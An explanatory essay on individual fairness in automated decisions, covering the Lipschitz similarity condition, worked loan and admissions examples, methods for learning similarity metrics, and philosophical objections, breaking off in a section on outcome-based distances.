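# Individual fairness through similarity metrics, and the cost of using outcome distance in place of feature distance

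## The rule that similar people should get similar decisions

Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision receive similar decisions. Computer scientists developed it as a standard for automated decisions in areas such as lending, college admissions and advertising. The other main family of standards, group fairness, compares averages, such as the shares of women and men whose loans a bank approves. Individual fairness compares one person with another, so applying it requires a measure of how different two people are.

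A lender records each loan applicant's income, debts and payment history. These facts are the applicant's features, written together as x. For past customers the lender also knows whether the loan ended in repayment or default. That outcome is the label, which a model learns to predict. The risk, r(x), is the true probability of default among people whose features are x. If r(x) is 0.1, one in ten people with those features will default, but r(x) can't be used to tell which one. Nobody can observe r(x) directly, so a model trained on old loans gives each new applicant a score, often an estimate of the risk. The lender turns the score into a decision, usually with a cut-off. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (de Raaij, 2026), a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives the example of American FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. A common cut-off for prime-rate loans is 620, which corresponds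 to a default rate of 18%.

Characteristics such as race, sex, religion and disability are called protected attributes because discrimination based on them is a concern and often illegal. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains why deleting these attributes from the data usually fails to prevent discrimination. Visits to Pinterest were only slightly correlated with being female, but a browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they identify gender with high accuracy. A model trained without the column for sex can therefore use the remaining columns as a substitute. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or people of colour, similarly relies on the correlation between address and race.

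The idea behind individual fairness goes back to Aristotle's principle of treating like cases alike, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces to the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Politics*. The entry also gives the standard objection that the principle is empty until someone specifies which features make two cases alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) applies that objection to protected groups. A man and a woman with the same income and payment history count as alike only if the comparison omits sex, and consistency alone gives no reason to omit it.

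### Why equal approval rates fall short

The modern version of the principle comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, which later writers usually cite by its 2012 conference publication. Its five authors were dissatisfied with statistical parity, the condition that groups receive each decision at the same rate. For a loan and a protected group S, parity means

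P(approve | member of S) = P(approve | not a member of S).

"Fairness Through Awareness" acknowledges that parity has advantages. If parity holds exactly, the decision carries no information about whether a person belongs to group S, so hidden correlates of membership can't make the overall approval rates differ between groups. But equal rates don't determine which members of S the lender approves, and the paper's counterexamples rely on this.

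One of them is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A lender who dislikes S approves the members of S least able to repay, at the same rate as it approves everyone else. The loans go bad, and the lender can then cite that record to justify refusing S in future. A lender without malice builds the same bad record if it picks members of S at random while vetting other applicants carefully. Dwork and colleagues mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. De Raaij gives an example with two groups of four people, each containing two qualified people. The classifier accepts the two qualified people in one group and the two unqualified people in the other. Both groups have an acceptance rate of one half, so parity holds.

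Subset targeting exploits the fact that parity for a whole group does not imply parity for its parts. An advertiser can show a product to the members of S who are likely to want it, and to an equal share of outsiders who almost certainly don't. Exposure is equal, yet nearly everyone who clicks belongs to S. In a more harmful example from the same paper, parity is required for people who are HIV-positive, and an advertiser especially wants to reach those who have AIDS. It can show them more advertisements, show fewer to other HIV-positive people, and still meet the required overall rate.

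### The Lipschitz condition

In place of a limit on group averages, Dwork and colleagues put a limit on every pair of people:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all x and y.

Here x and y are two people and M is the decision rule. M(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each decision that x might receive, such as 0.9 for approval and 0.1 for refusal. (The paper calls these possible decisions "outcomes", a word better kept for what happens to the loan.) The similarity metric d gives the distance between two people for this particular decision, which is 0 if they should receive the same treatment. D is a distance between two lists of probabilities. The distance between two people's lists must therefore never exceed the distance between the people.

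Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition. Many later papers put a constant in front of d. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) does this and still treats the inequality as the canonical formulation of individual fairness. In the original paper the constant is 1, so the scale of d determines how much decisions may differ. A strict metric is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from x to z is never more than the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. The basic rule works without the triangle inequality, but some of the original paper's theorems need it.

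The usual choice for D is statistical distance, also called total variation distance. For two lists of probabilities P and Q over the possible decisions a, it is

D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

When only two decisions are possible, the statistical distance is the gap between the two approval probabilities. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an admissions example. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school, so the metric puts them 0.01 apart. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the metric does not include wealth. A model trained on past admissions gives the richer applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance. The statistical distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, twenty times the 0.01 that the condition allows.

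Statistical distance runs from 0 to 1, so d must use the same scale, with values close to 1 for very dissimilar people. Dwork and colleagues also offer a version of D with no upper limit, which takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of receiving the same decision. This version is stricter about rare decisions. If one person has a 1% chance of approval and another has a 0.1% chance, their statistical distance is 0.009, while the ratio version gives log 10, about 2.3.

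Two people, the distance between them and their two sets of probabilities are enough to prove a breach of the condition. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that under any notion of individual fairness, each failure should likewise be provable with finite evidence. In practice, a rejected applicant sees only the refusal, not the probabilities, so collecting the evidence requires access to the system.

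Randomising decisions lets the probability of approval change gradually from one applicant to the next, which a plain yes or no cannot do. Under a fixed cut-off, an applicant just above the line has approval probability 1 and an applicant just below it has 0, so D = 1 for two nearly identical people. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that where features vary continuously, any yes/no rule that does not treat everyone alike must give different decisions to some pair of people within any given distance of each other, however small. Fleisher cites a related criticism from the philosophy of law, that a strict like-cases rule would forbid a minimum driving age.

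### The best decision rule under the condition

Many decision rules satisfy the condition for a given metric, and the decision-maker may pick among them. Dwork and colleagues represent its interests with a loss function L(x, a), the cost of giving decision a to person x. The lender then solves an optimisation problem:

minimise Σₓ Σₐ M(x)(a) · L(x, a)

subject to D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair, with each M(x) a proper list of probabilities.

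The original formulation averages the loss over people instead of summing it, which gives the same solution. With statistical distance, the loss and the limits are both linear in the unknown probabilities, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. For a yes/no decision, each pair of people x and y contributes two inequalities: x's approval probability minus y's is at most d(x, y), and so is y's minus x's. A thousand applicants form 499,500 pairs, which give 999,000 inequalities.

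Take three applicants, A, B and C, with d(A,B) = 0.1, d(B,C) = 0.3 and d(A,C) = 0.4. The lender expects A and B to repay and C to default. Rejecting A or B wrongly costs 1 each, and approving C wrongly costs 1.5. If a, b and c are the three approval probabilities, the expected loss is

(1 − a) + (1 − b) + 1.5c.

Without the condition, the lender would approve A and B, reject C and lose nothing. The condition rules this out because A's probability of approval can exceed C's by at most 0.4, and B's can exceed C's by at most 0.3. Suppose the lender starts with c = 0, a = 0.4 and b = 0.3. Raising c by 0.01 adds 0.015 to the lender's loss, but it lets a and b rise by 0.01 each, which reduces the loss by 0.02. Raising c therefore lowers the total loss until a reaches 1, at c = 0.6. After that only b can rise, and the 0.01 reduction is smaller than the 0.015 increase. The best probabilities are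 therefore a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.6.

| Decision rule | A | B | C | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness condition | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rule under the condition | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Best identical treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row is also the best the lender could do without randomising. All three distances are below 1, so a yes/no rule would have to give everyone the same answer. Randomising reduces the lender's loss from the fairness constraint from 1.5 to 1.0.

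If the lender draws separate random numbers for B and C, they will get different decisions 42% of the time, although they are only 0.3 apart. The original condition allows this because it limits only the probabilities. Wu and colleagues apply the limit to the decisions people actually get, and show that a single random threshold satisfies it. The lender draws one number between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose probability is at least that number. B and C then get different decisions 30% of the time, and C never gets a loan when A or B is refused one. Keeping the same threshold also answers a common objection to randomised decisions, that one person could apply twice with the same record and get two different answers. The drawback is that the total number of loans is less predictable, because one draw decides every application. In the example, all three applicants get loans whenever the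 number is 0.6 or lower.

Treating everyone identically satisfies the condition under any metric, because if M(x) is the same for everybody, the left side of the inequality is 0, and no distance is smaller than that. Fleisher objects that a system that advises a college to reject every applicant would therefore satisfy the condition, even though capable applicants could rightly complain. In another of his cases, the makers of a tool that scores the risk of reoffending raise everyone's score by the same large amount, which leaves the gaps between people's scores unchanged. Aristotle's proportional equality is more demanding, since it also requires suitably unequal treatment of unequal cases. In the optimisation problem, only the lender's loss function discourages uniform treatment. Fleisher concludes that the condition cannot define fairness and is better seen as one tool among several. His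 objection is sound against the condition as a definition, but the condition can still serve as a check on unequal treatment.

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, point out that a model can satisfy the condition for every pair in its training data and still violate it in the wider population. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they also construct a task for which a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate predictor exists, but no efficient algorithm required to be perfectly fair can find one much better than guessing. They therefore allow the difference in treatment between two randomly drawn people to exceed d(x, y) plus a small slack γ with probability at most α. This relaxed condition generalizes from a large enough sample to the population, but it gives no firm guarantee to a particular person or a very small group.

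### Who supplies the distance

The result in the example depended entirely on three assumed distances. Had C been at distance 1 from both A and B, the lender could have rejected C without loss. A metric can also place most of a protected group far from most other people. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, the protected group S is a tenth of the population, and a metric that tracks credit scores places nine-tenths of S in a low-scoring cluster with an equal number of outsiders. A hostile lender sends everyone in that cluster an insulting advertisement, which drives away 90% of S but only 10% of everybody else, even though the lender treats similar people alike. The condition guarantees approximate statistical parity only when the two groups are close together under d.

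"Fairness Through Awareness" expects a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it, rather than leaving such a choice to the lender. It calls for the metric to be public and open to continual revision. Ideally, the metric would express the truth about who is similar for the task, and otherwise society's best available approximation. The paper describes justifying the metric's availability as "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework".

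Critics have mostly agreed, and some think the problem is harder than the paper acknowledged. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that defining the metric seems to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) objects to the original paper's phrase "as agreed upon by society" because people hold competing theories of what makes two individuals similar, and the phrase hides the need to choose between them. In Fleisher's admissions example, for instance, somebody had to make the moral judgment to leave out family wealth before measuring anything. More recently, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that the metric depends on context and often needs expert input, and Zhao and Ng write that the principle can be applied only after someone has specified a meaningful structure of comparison.

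Dwork and colleagues answered in part that institutions already use metrics, openly or not, and that publishing them would at least let others dispute them. Colleges combine grades and test scores, and lenders rely on credit scores. But a credit score is a single number, which they say reads more naturally as a measure of quality than of similarity. Two people with the same score may have very different records. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes the same thinking in hiring, where people often call it meritocracy when an employer treats applicants with similar predicted performance similarly. The chapter adds that an employer could just as easily predict who will accept low pay and treat those applicants alike, because the rule alone has "little normative substance beyond consistency".

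Building a similarity metric from features, whether by hand or from data, is slow and contentious. A common shortcut is to count two people as similar when their recorded or predicted outcomes are close. The distance between two borrowers is then zero if both repaid, or nearly zero if a model gives them almost the same chance of repaying, however different their features are.

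## How a distance between people's features is chosen or learned

The simplest feature distance uses weights that somebody sets by hand. A lender picks the features that matter for the decision, gives each one a weight, and combines the differences between two people:

d(x, x′) = √( w₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + w₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … ).

Here x₁ is one person's first feature, x′₁ is the other person's, and w₁ is the feature's weight. A weight of 0 removes a feature from the comparison, which is how a college would leave out family wealth.

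The units matter as much as the choice of features. Suppose Priya earns $40,000 a year and has missed two payments, and a lender wants to know which of two other applicants is more like her. Quentin earns $42,000 and has missed six payments. Rosa earns $50,000 and has missed two. If income and missed payments each have a weight of 1, Quentin is closer to Priya when income is measured in dollars, but Rosa is closer when it is measured in tens of thousands of dollars.

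| Unit of income | Priya to Quentin | Priya to Rosa | More like Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4.5 | 10.0 | Quentin |
| $10,000 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Rosa |

Moving from the smaller unit to the larger one has the same effect as dividing the weight on income by 100. Under the Lipschitz condition, the lender also chooses the overall scale. If it divides the second row by 10, Priya's and Rosa's chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1, and if it divides by 5, they may differ by at most 0.2.

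No calculation settles these choices. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting the time until an event, warns that different definitions of similarity can introduce bias.

### Distances that combine features

Most work on learning a metric uses a more general form, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis:

d²(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′).

Σ is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per feature, and the formula reduces the list of differences to a single number. The entries on the diagonal of Σ are the weights from before. The other entries let a difference in one feature add to or cancel a difference in another. Take income and yearly debt payments, both in units of $10,000, and let Σ have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The formula then becomes

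d² = (difference in income − difference in debt payments)².

Two applicants are at distance 0 if one earns $20,000 more than the other and also pays $20,000 more on debts, because only the money left after debt payments counts. Σ therefore determines which differences between people matter, how much they matter, and which combinations of differences don't matter. The only mathematical requirement on Σ is that d² is never negative. Any Σ that meets this requirement can be written as AAᵀ, where A converts the original features into a list of derived ones, and d is the ordinary straight-line distance between those lists. In the debt example, the list has a single entry, income minus debt payments.

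*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) describes a Mahalanobis-type distance as the usual choice because it allows for features on different scales. The standard statistical version sets Σ to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. If incomes among the applicants have a standard deviation of $20,000, missed payments have one of 2, and the two are uncorrelated, Priya is 2.0 from Quentin and 0.5 from Rosa whatever the unit of income. But the weights depend on the applicant pool. If next year's incomes vary more widely, the distance between Priya and Rosa shrinks even though neither has changed. A wider spread of incomes is no reason to give income less weight in a loan decision.

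Dwork and colleagues expected machine learning to supply part of a metric, mainly the distances between people in the same group, but thought comparisons across groups might need human insight. One suggestion was to build a metric for people outside the protected group first, then use expert knowledge to match each member of the group to an outsider in an equivalent position. They left open how many questions a panel of experts would have to answer to get every distance right to within a fixed factor. A panel can't score every pair in a large population. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) considered a panel that scores a small sample of pairs, and pointed out that no method working from a sample can guarantee the fairness condition for every pair.

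### Asking an arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, worked out which questions to ask a "human fairness arbiter", and in what order, to learn a metric. The arbiter is someone fair-minded who knows the field and has no explicit biases, and doesn't have to describe a metric or give reasons. In a numerical question, the arbiter says how far apart two people are. Ilvento treats these questions as demanding, since few people are used to giving such numbers consistently. In a triplet question, the arbiter says only whether person a is closer to b or to c, which should be much easier.

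Under the Lipschitz condition, a working metric that puts two people farther apart than they really are permits too large a gap in their treatment, while one that puts them too close together only makes the condition stricter. Ilvento therefore looks for approximations, called submetrics, that never exceed the true distance by more than a small error α. A metric that sets every distance to 0 would qualify but would require everyone to be treated identically, so she also tracks how many pairs keep a reasonable fraction of their true distance.

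The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one person, r, as the representative.
2. Sort everyone else by their distance from r, using only triplet questions.
3. Ask for the numerical distance from r to the first and last people in the sorted list. If the two answers differ by more than α, split the list in half and repeat the step on each half. Otherwise give everyone in that stretch the smaller distance.
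4. Set the distance between any two people x and y to the gap between their distances from r.

The last step doesn't overestimate the distance between x and y, because of the triangle inequality. If x is 0.5 from r and y is 0.2 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.3 apart. But the estimate can be far too low. If x and y are both 0.5 from r, the procedure estimates their distance as 0, though the true distance could be anything up to 1.

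Sorting 1,000 people takes roughly 10,000 triplet questions. The number of numerical questions grows only with 1/α or the logarithm of the number of people, whichever is larger. A complete table of distances between 1,000 people would require 499,500 numerical answers.

Using several representatives reduces the underestimates. Each gives an estimate for a pair, and the largest is still safe to use. The shortfall for a pair is never more than twice the distance from a representative to the nearer of the two people, so most people should be close to a representative. Ilvento shows that choosing representatives at random works if people cluster tightly enough. In one of her illustrations, 31% of the points have at least 4% of the population within a distance of 0.1. At that density, her formula gives about 155 representatives for a 95% chance of good coverage. Each needs its own sorted list,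 so 1,000 people would require around 1.5 million triplet questions. Ilvento calls these figures conservative and suggests, for instance, skipping candidates who are very close to an existing representative, but the method still needs a great many easy questions to reduce the number of hard ones.

To cover new applicants, a program must learn from their features whether each one is within a given distance of each representative. Ilvento assumes this is possible. If arbiters agree with one another but no program can learn their judgments, she thinks the case for automating the decision deserves serious scrutiny.

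The main results also assume a single arbiter, or several who always agree, with opinions that stay fixed and consistent. A relaxed version lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide and give slightly inaccurate numbers. Ilvento proposes taking the smallest of the arbiters' distances when they disagree slightly. Large disagreements need discussion, and she leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy.

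### Learning from groups and from labelled pairs

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, ask for less precise judgments. They represent each word or person's record as an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a trained model, and learn the matrix Σ that defines distances between embeddings. They call two people comparable if they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

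Their first method, FACE, learns from groups of comparable examples. It treats each embedding as the sum of a part that comes from sensitive attributes, such as race or sex, a part that comes from relevant attributes, and some noise. The relevant part hardly varies within a comparable group, so most of the variation must come from the sensitive part. FACE finds the directions in which group members differ most and chooses Σ so that differences along them add nothing to the distance. Suppose two comparable records have the embeddings (3, 1) and (7, 1.1). Nearly all of the difference is in the first number, so once FACE removes that direction, the two records are very close together.

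The other method, EXPLORE, needs only pairs that people have labelled comparable or not. It assumes that

P(a person labels the pair comparable) = 2 / (1 + exp(d²)).

The probability is 1 at distance 0, 0.54 when d² is 1, and 0.09 when d² is 3. EXPLORE then searches for the Σ that makes the observed labels most likely.

FACE learns more from each example than EXPLORE does, but it needs groups whose members differ only in irrelevant ways. If the members also differ in relevant ways, the learned distance ignores some of those differences too. FACE's error bound has one term that shrinks as examples are added and another, caused by relevant differences within groups, that remains regardless of the amount of data. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend EXPLORE where people disagree about who is comparable.

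They tested both methods on word embeddings in which European-American and African-American names had different associations with pleasant and unpleasant words. FACE learned from 1,200 popular baby names in New York City, on the reasoning that a system screening résumés should treat all names alike. EXPLORE learned from 50,000 pairs of names labeled comparable and 50,000 pairs labeled incomparable, each made up of a positive and a negative word. Each method removed five of seven unwanted associations involving race, sex or age, though FACE did so with 50 directions taken out. Harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained. Neither method removed the association between gendered words and mathematics versus the arts.

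The test on data about people was weaker because recorded income took the place of human judgment about who was comparable. Mukherjee and colleagues used Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They labelled two people comparable if the two were in the same income group and of opposite gender, and incomparable if they were in different income groups. A classifier trained with the resulting metric had a balanced accuracy of 79.4%, against 82.9% for an ordinary one, while its consistency under a change of marital status rose from 0.848 to 0.966. Most of that gain came from the training method, which had already reached 0.934 with an earlier metric.

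### Former jurors and COMPAS

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*, collected judgments about people. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The journalism organisation ProPublica had published records on 7,214 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Wang and colleagues showed the demographic details and criminal history of 200 of these defendants to 29 Americans recruited online who reported having served on a jury. For each defendant, the respondents rated the likelihood of another crime within two years on a five-point scale, decided whether to grant bail, and stated their confidence. The survey took about 71 minutes on average. After removing people who failed attention checks or finished in under 45 minutes,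 the researchers kept 20, whose accuracy was 62.4%.

The respondents applied very different standards. On average, they granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they had rated extremely likely to reoffend, but one granted it to 76.5% of such defendants and another to none.

Three existing algorithms then learned Mahalanobis metrics from the ratings of 140 defendants, and the metrics were tested on the other 60. This was repeated ten times. The learned metrics were slightly better at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours than straight-line distance or the Mahalanobis distance based on the inverse covariance matrix. They were clearly better than both on triplets, which tested whether defendants with closer ratings were also closer under the metric.

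When the researchers replaced the respondents' ratings with COMPAS's own scores, their metric seems to have beaten straight-line distance by less than the "large margin" they reported. In their table, the share of triplets in the wrong order fell from 0.40 to between 0.37 and 0.39 in the harder comparisons, and from 0.35 to 0.30 at best in the easier ones, with a reported spread of 0.03 to 0.06 around each figure.

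A deeper problem is that Wang and colleagues inferred similarity from risk ratings instead of asking respondents who was similar to whom. They assumed that two defendants with the same rating were similar, and that closer ratings meant greater similarity. They chose this design because records of past ratings are easier to find than new comparisons. The survey also rewarded accurate prediction by paying a bonus for each bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do. The algorithms therefore learned a distance between features that tracks predicted reoffending, which may differ from what the respondents would have thought fair.

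### Triplet questions with unreliable answers

In May 2026 Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, returned to direct questions about similarity, without numerical answers and without an infallible arbiter. Their experts answer only triplet questions, such as whether one chest X-ray is more like a second or a third in its evidence of pneumonia. (In Ilvento's relaxed version an arbiter may decline a close comparison but may not get one wrong.)

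Mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from 1952. For person i and two others, j and k,

P(expert says j is closer) = exp(d²(i,k)) / [exp(d²(i,j)) + exp(d²(i,k))].

If the squared distances are 1 to j and 3 to k, the expert gives the right answer 88% of the time. If they are equal, the expert chooses each with probability one half. How often experts' answers vary therefore helps show how large the distances are, so there is no need to ask experts for numbers.

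Olson and colleagues assume that the true metric has the Mahalanobis form with a matrix K = AAᵀ, where A reduces the features to a few derived ones. For each answer, let m be the squared distance to the person the expert judged farther minus the squared distance to the person judged nearer. The algorithm looks for the A that minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(−m)).

An answer that agrees with the metric by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to the total, and one that contradicts it by the same margin adds 2.13. The obvious method is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts A in the direction that lowers the average fastest. It is not guaranteed to reach the true A quickly from a poor starting point, because the average is well behaved only near the true A.

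The algorithm therefore begins with a spectral step, which uses eigenvectors. For each person i, it sets up a random walk among the other people, and each of the expert's answers pushes the walk towards the person judged farther from i. In the long run, the walk spends more time on people who are farther from i, and the logarithm of the time spent on each person gives their squared distance from i, up to an unknown constant. Centring the table of distances cancels these constants. Solving an eigenvector problem then turns the table into a first estimate of A, which gradient descent refines.

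Olson and colleagues prove that the error in the final matrix is at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n,

where T is the number of descent steps and n is the number of people. The first term disappears quickly, so the size of the sample limits the accuracy. The theorem needs assumptions about how features vary, and it doesn't give the constant, so it can't tell a lender how many people would be enough.

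The experiments tested whether a model that is fair under the learned metric is also fair under the true one. The researchers used synthetic data and real records on employment, credit card default, diabetes and other subjects, reduced to 20 derived features. In every case they generated a "true" metric at random and used it to simulate the experts' answers. They then trained a neural network to be accurate and to satisfy individual fairness under the learned metric, and measured its fairness under both metrics.

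The paper's preferred measure, ζ, moves each person to a nearby point where the network does worse and divides the new error by the old one. A value close to 1 indicates fairness. In the five datasets of the main text, ζ differed by 0.14% to 0.60% between the two metrics. An appendix adds the worst case, the largest ratio of the gap in two people's treatment to the distance between them. This ratio is the smallest constant with which the Lipschitz condition would hold for every pair.

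| Data | Worst ratio, learned metric | Worst ratio, true metric | ζ, learned | ζ, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2.42 | 2.52 | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Employment | 7.38 | 6.45 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Credit card default | 2.47 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 1.003 |
| Communities and crime | 6.20 | 5.89 | 1.110 | 1.183 |
| Synthetic, moderately correlated features | 13.62 | 26.14 | 0.999 | 1.002 |

On credit card default, the worst ratio under the learned metric was 160% higher than under the true one. The error in the last row is more worrying, because an auditor using the learned metric would have found a worst ratio only about half as large as the real one. Olson and colleagues explain that a maximum over many noisy pairs is unstable, and that a tiny error in a tiny distance can greatly change a ratio. That is a good reason to prefer ζ as a summary, but the original condition protects every pair, and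 the people in pairs with tiny distances have the strongest claim to equal treatment. The results show that fairness carries over on average when experts behave as the model assumes, but not whether real experts behave that way, since no person answered a question.

### Objections that better learning does not remove

Some criticisms would apply even to a metric learned without error. For example, Fleisher points out that a college can satisfy the condition by rejecting everyone. A defender might reply that such a policy is unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a capable applicant who called it unfair would have an apt complaint.

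He also argues that human arbiters may share biases they aren't aware of. Averaging over many arbiters cancels random mistakes, but if they all place Black applicants 0.1 too far from equally qualified white applicants, the average will also be 0.1 too far. Ilvento calls this kind of error an overestimate, and it allows unfair treatment. Fleisher wrote that he knew of no explicit discussion of implicit bias in this research, but Ilvento had proposed a check. The system asks an arbiter whether a sensitive feature should affect a judgment, and if the answer is no, it shows other arbiters the same comparison with that information removed or altered. She didn't consider this a complete solution. Fleisher proposes checking group statistics as well, since they can reveal bias that is visible only in aggregate.

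Fleisher's third objection is that a metric can't give any guidance without prior moral judgments. He imagines two universities whose admissions systems both take race into account. One has learned from a history of favouring white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism also holds Black students back after admission. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to correct for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar. Each system satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric, so choosing between the two metrics requires a prior view about fairness. He grants that a metric could still help collect such views and apply them consistently.

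The fourth objection is that some values have no common measure. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and a test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions, and an admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320. The committee still can't decide, although Claire's new application is clearly better than her old one. Fleisher measures each application's distance from an ideal student. Because the committee is undecided both times, Bridget's distance should equal both Claire's old distance and her new one. But Claire's new distance should also be smaller than her old one, and no set of distances can meet all three requirements.

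This argument is weaker than the others as an objection to similarity metrics. It infers from the committee's inability to choose that the two students are equally far from the ideal, an inference that someone who believes in incommensurable values should reject. A similarity metric also doesn't have to rank anyone. It can place Bridget and Claire far apart because they are different kinds of student, which leaves the committee free to treat them differently. Incommensurability is still a problem wherever a metric must specify exactly how much volunteering offsets how many test points.

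*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) takes the metric as given and shows how to manipulate decisions without breaking the fairness condition. The method works because the condition forbids only increases in the gaps between people. Suppose a fair system scores applicants from 0 to 1. A manipulator gives everyone between 0.4 and 0.5 a score of 0.4, and lowers everyone above 0.5 by 0.1 to keep the gaps from growing. If 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a score of 0.48, and 20% of each group are above 0.5, group A's average falls by 0.068 and group B's by 0.036. Räz proves that this kind of manipulation hurts the group with more people in the chosen range at least as much as the other group, provided that equal shares of both groups lie above the range.

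He also proves that a manipulator can reverse the order of people within a range. For example, the manipulator can reflect scores between 0.4 and 0.5 downwards around 0.4, so that 0.42 becomes 0.38 and 0.48 becomes 0.32, and lower every score above 0.5 by 0.2. No gap between two people's scores grows, but the applicant who scored 0.42 now ranks above the one who scored 0.48. A lender could use this to bring about the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues designed their condition to prevent. The manipulation works against a group only if the groups' scores have different distributions, and it also harms anyone else in the range. A check for statistical parity would catch some cases, and a requirement to preserve the order of scores would rule out the reversal.

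Räz also shows that if the data distinguish every person from every other, and the metric puts any two different people at distance 1, then every decision rule satisfies the condition. Adding features can therefore weaken the protection, because each one could be used to justify treating two people differently.

Defenders can answer such objections with Dwork and colleagues' case for a public metric, which at least opens these choices to debate. Ilvento adds that arguments over a metric concern specific pairs of people, and she expects these to be easier to settle than arguments about group statistics. Mukherjee and colleagues think that people mostly agree about what is fair in many areas, and that a metric can record that agreement. The case for a public metric is strongest against the complaint about prior moral judgments, because a college that published its metric would have to defend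 treating scores of 1250 and 1400 as similar or different.

Publishing the metric does less against the manipulations Räz describes, which change the decisions and leave the metric untouched. Räz agrees that making choices explicit has merit, but asks why they must take the form of distances when other requirements, such as preserving order, might serve better. Learned metrics can also be hard to interpret. A Mahalanobis matrix for 20 features has 210 independent entries, and if the features are derived from an embedding, few members of the public could say what any entry means.

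### What a feature metric costs

The simulated experiments of Olson and colleagues used about 840,000 judgments, because they covered 120 people and included each possible triplet with probability one half. At ten seconds per judgment, that is some 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Ten seconds is probably too low, since the former jurors in the COMPAS study spent about 21 seconds on each defendant and had only one record to read at a time. A real project would ask far fewer questions and accept a less accurate metric, though how much less accurate is unknown.

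The data must also contain the information the arbiters care about. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school. An arbiter would want to know whether the reason was illness or a suspension, and finding out takes time for every such applicant. The resulting metric applies to only one decision, so another decision needs new judgments.

The work of agreeing on a metric is the hardest part to estimate. Somebody has to choose the arbiters of similarity, settle their disputes and persuade the people affected to accept the result. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2020 that they knew of no widely accepted metric for most machine-learning tasks. A lender, by contrast, already has a label for every past loan and can compare labels without asking anyone to judge which borrowers are similar.

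## Replacing feature distance with outcome distance

A lender can measure the outcome distance between two borrowers as the gap between their recorded labels, their true risks of default, or a model's scores for them. Two borrowers can be close on one of these measures and far apart on another.

Suppose Sam and Tara each had a 0.10 risk of default when they borrowed, while Umar's risk was 0.60. Sam and Umar repaid, and Tara defaulted. The lender's model had given Sam a risk score of 0.14, Tara 0.22 and Umar 0.45.

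| Pair | Label distance | Risk distance | Prediction distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam and Tara | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Sam and Umar | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Label distance is |y − y′|, where y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. The lender can compute it from its own records alone, but these cover only people who have already borrowed. A new applicant has no label yet, and will never have one if the lender refuses the loan. Courts have the same problem. As *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* points out, they learn whether a prisoner will reoffend only by releasing that prisoner.

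Labels also reflect luck. If two borrowers have the same risk r of default and their outcomes are independent, the chance that one repays and the other defaults is 2r(1 − r), which is 18% when r is 0.10 and 50% when r is 0.50.

As a strict rule for decisions, label distance requires the lender to give everyone who will repay the same chance of approval, and everyone who will default the same chance as each other. But the lender sees only features, so a future repayer and a future defaulter with the same features must also get the same chance. If there is even one such pair, every applicant must get the same chance. Label distance is more useful for training a model on past loans, where the lender can penalise breaches instead of forbidding them.

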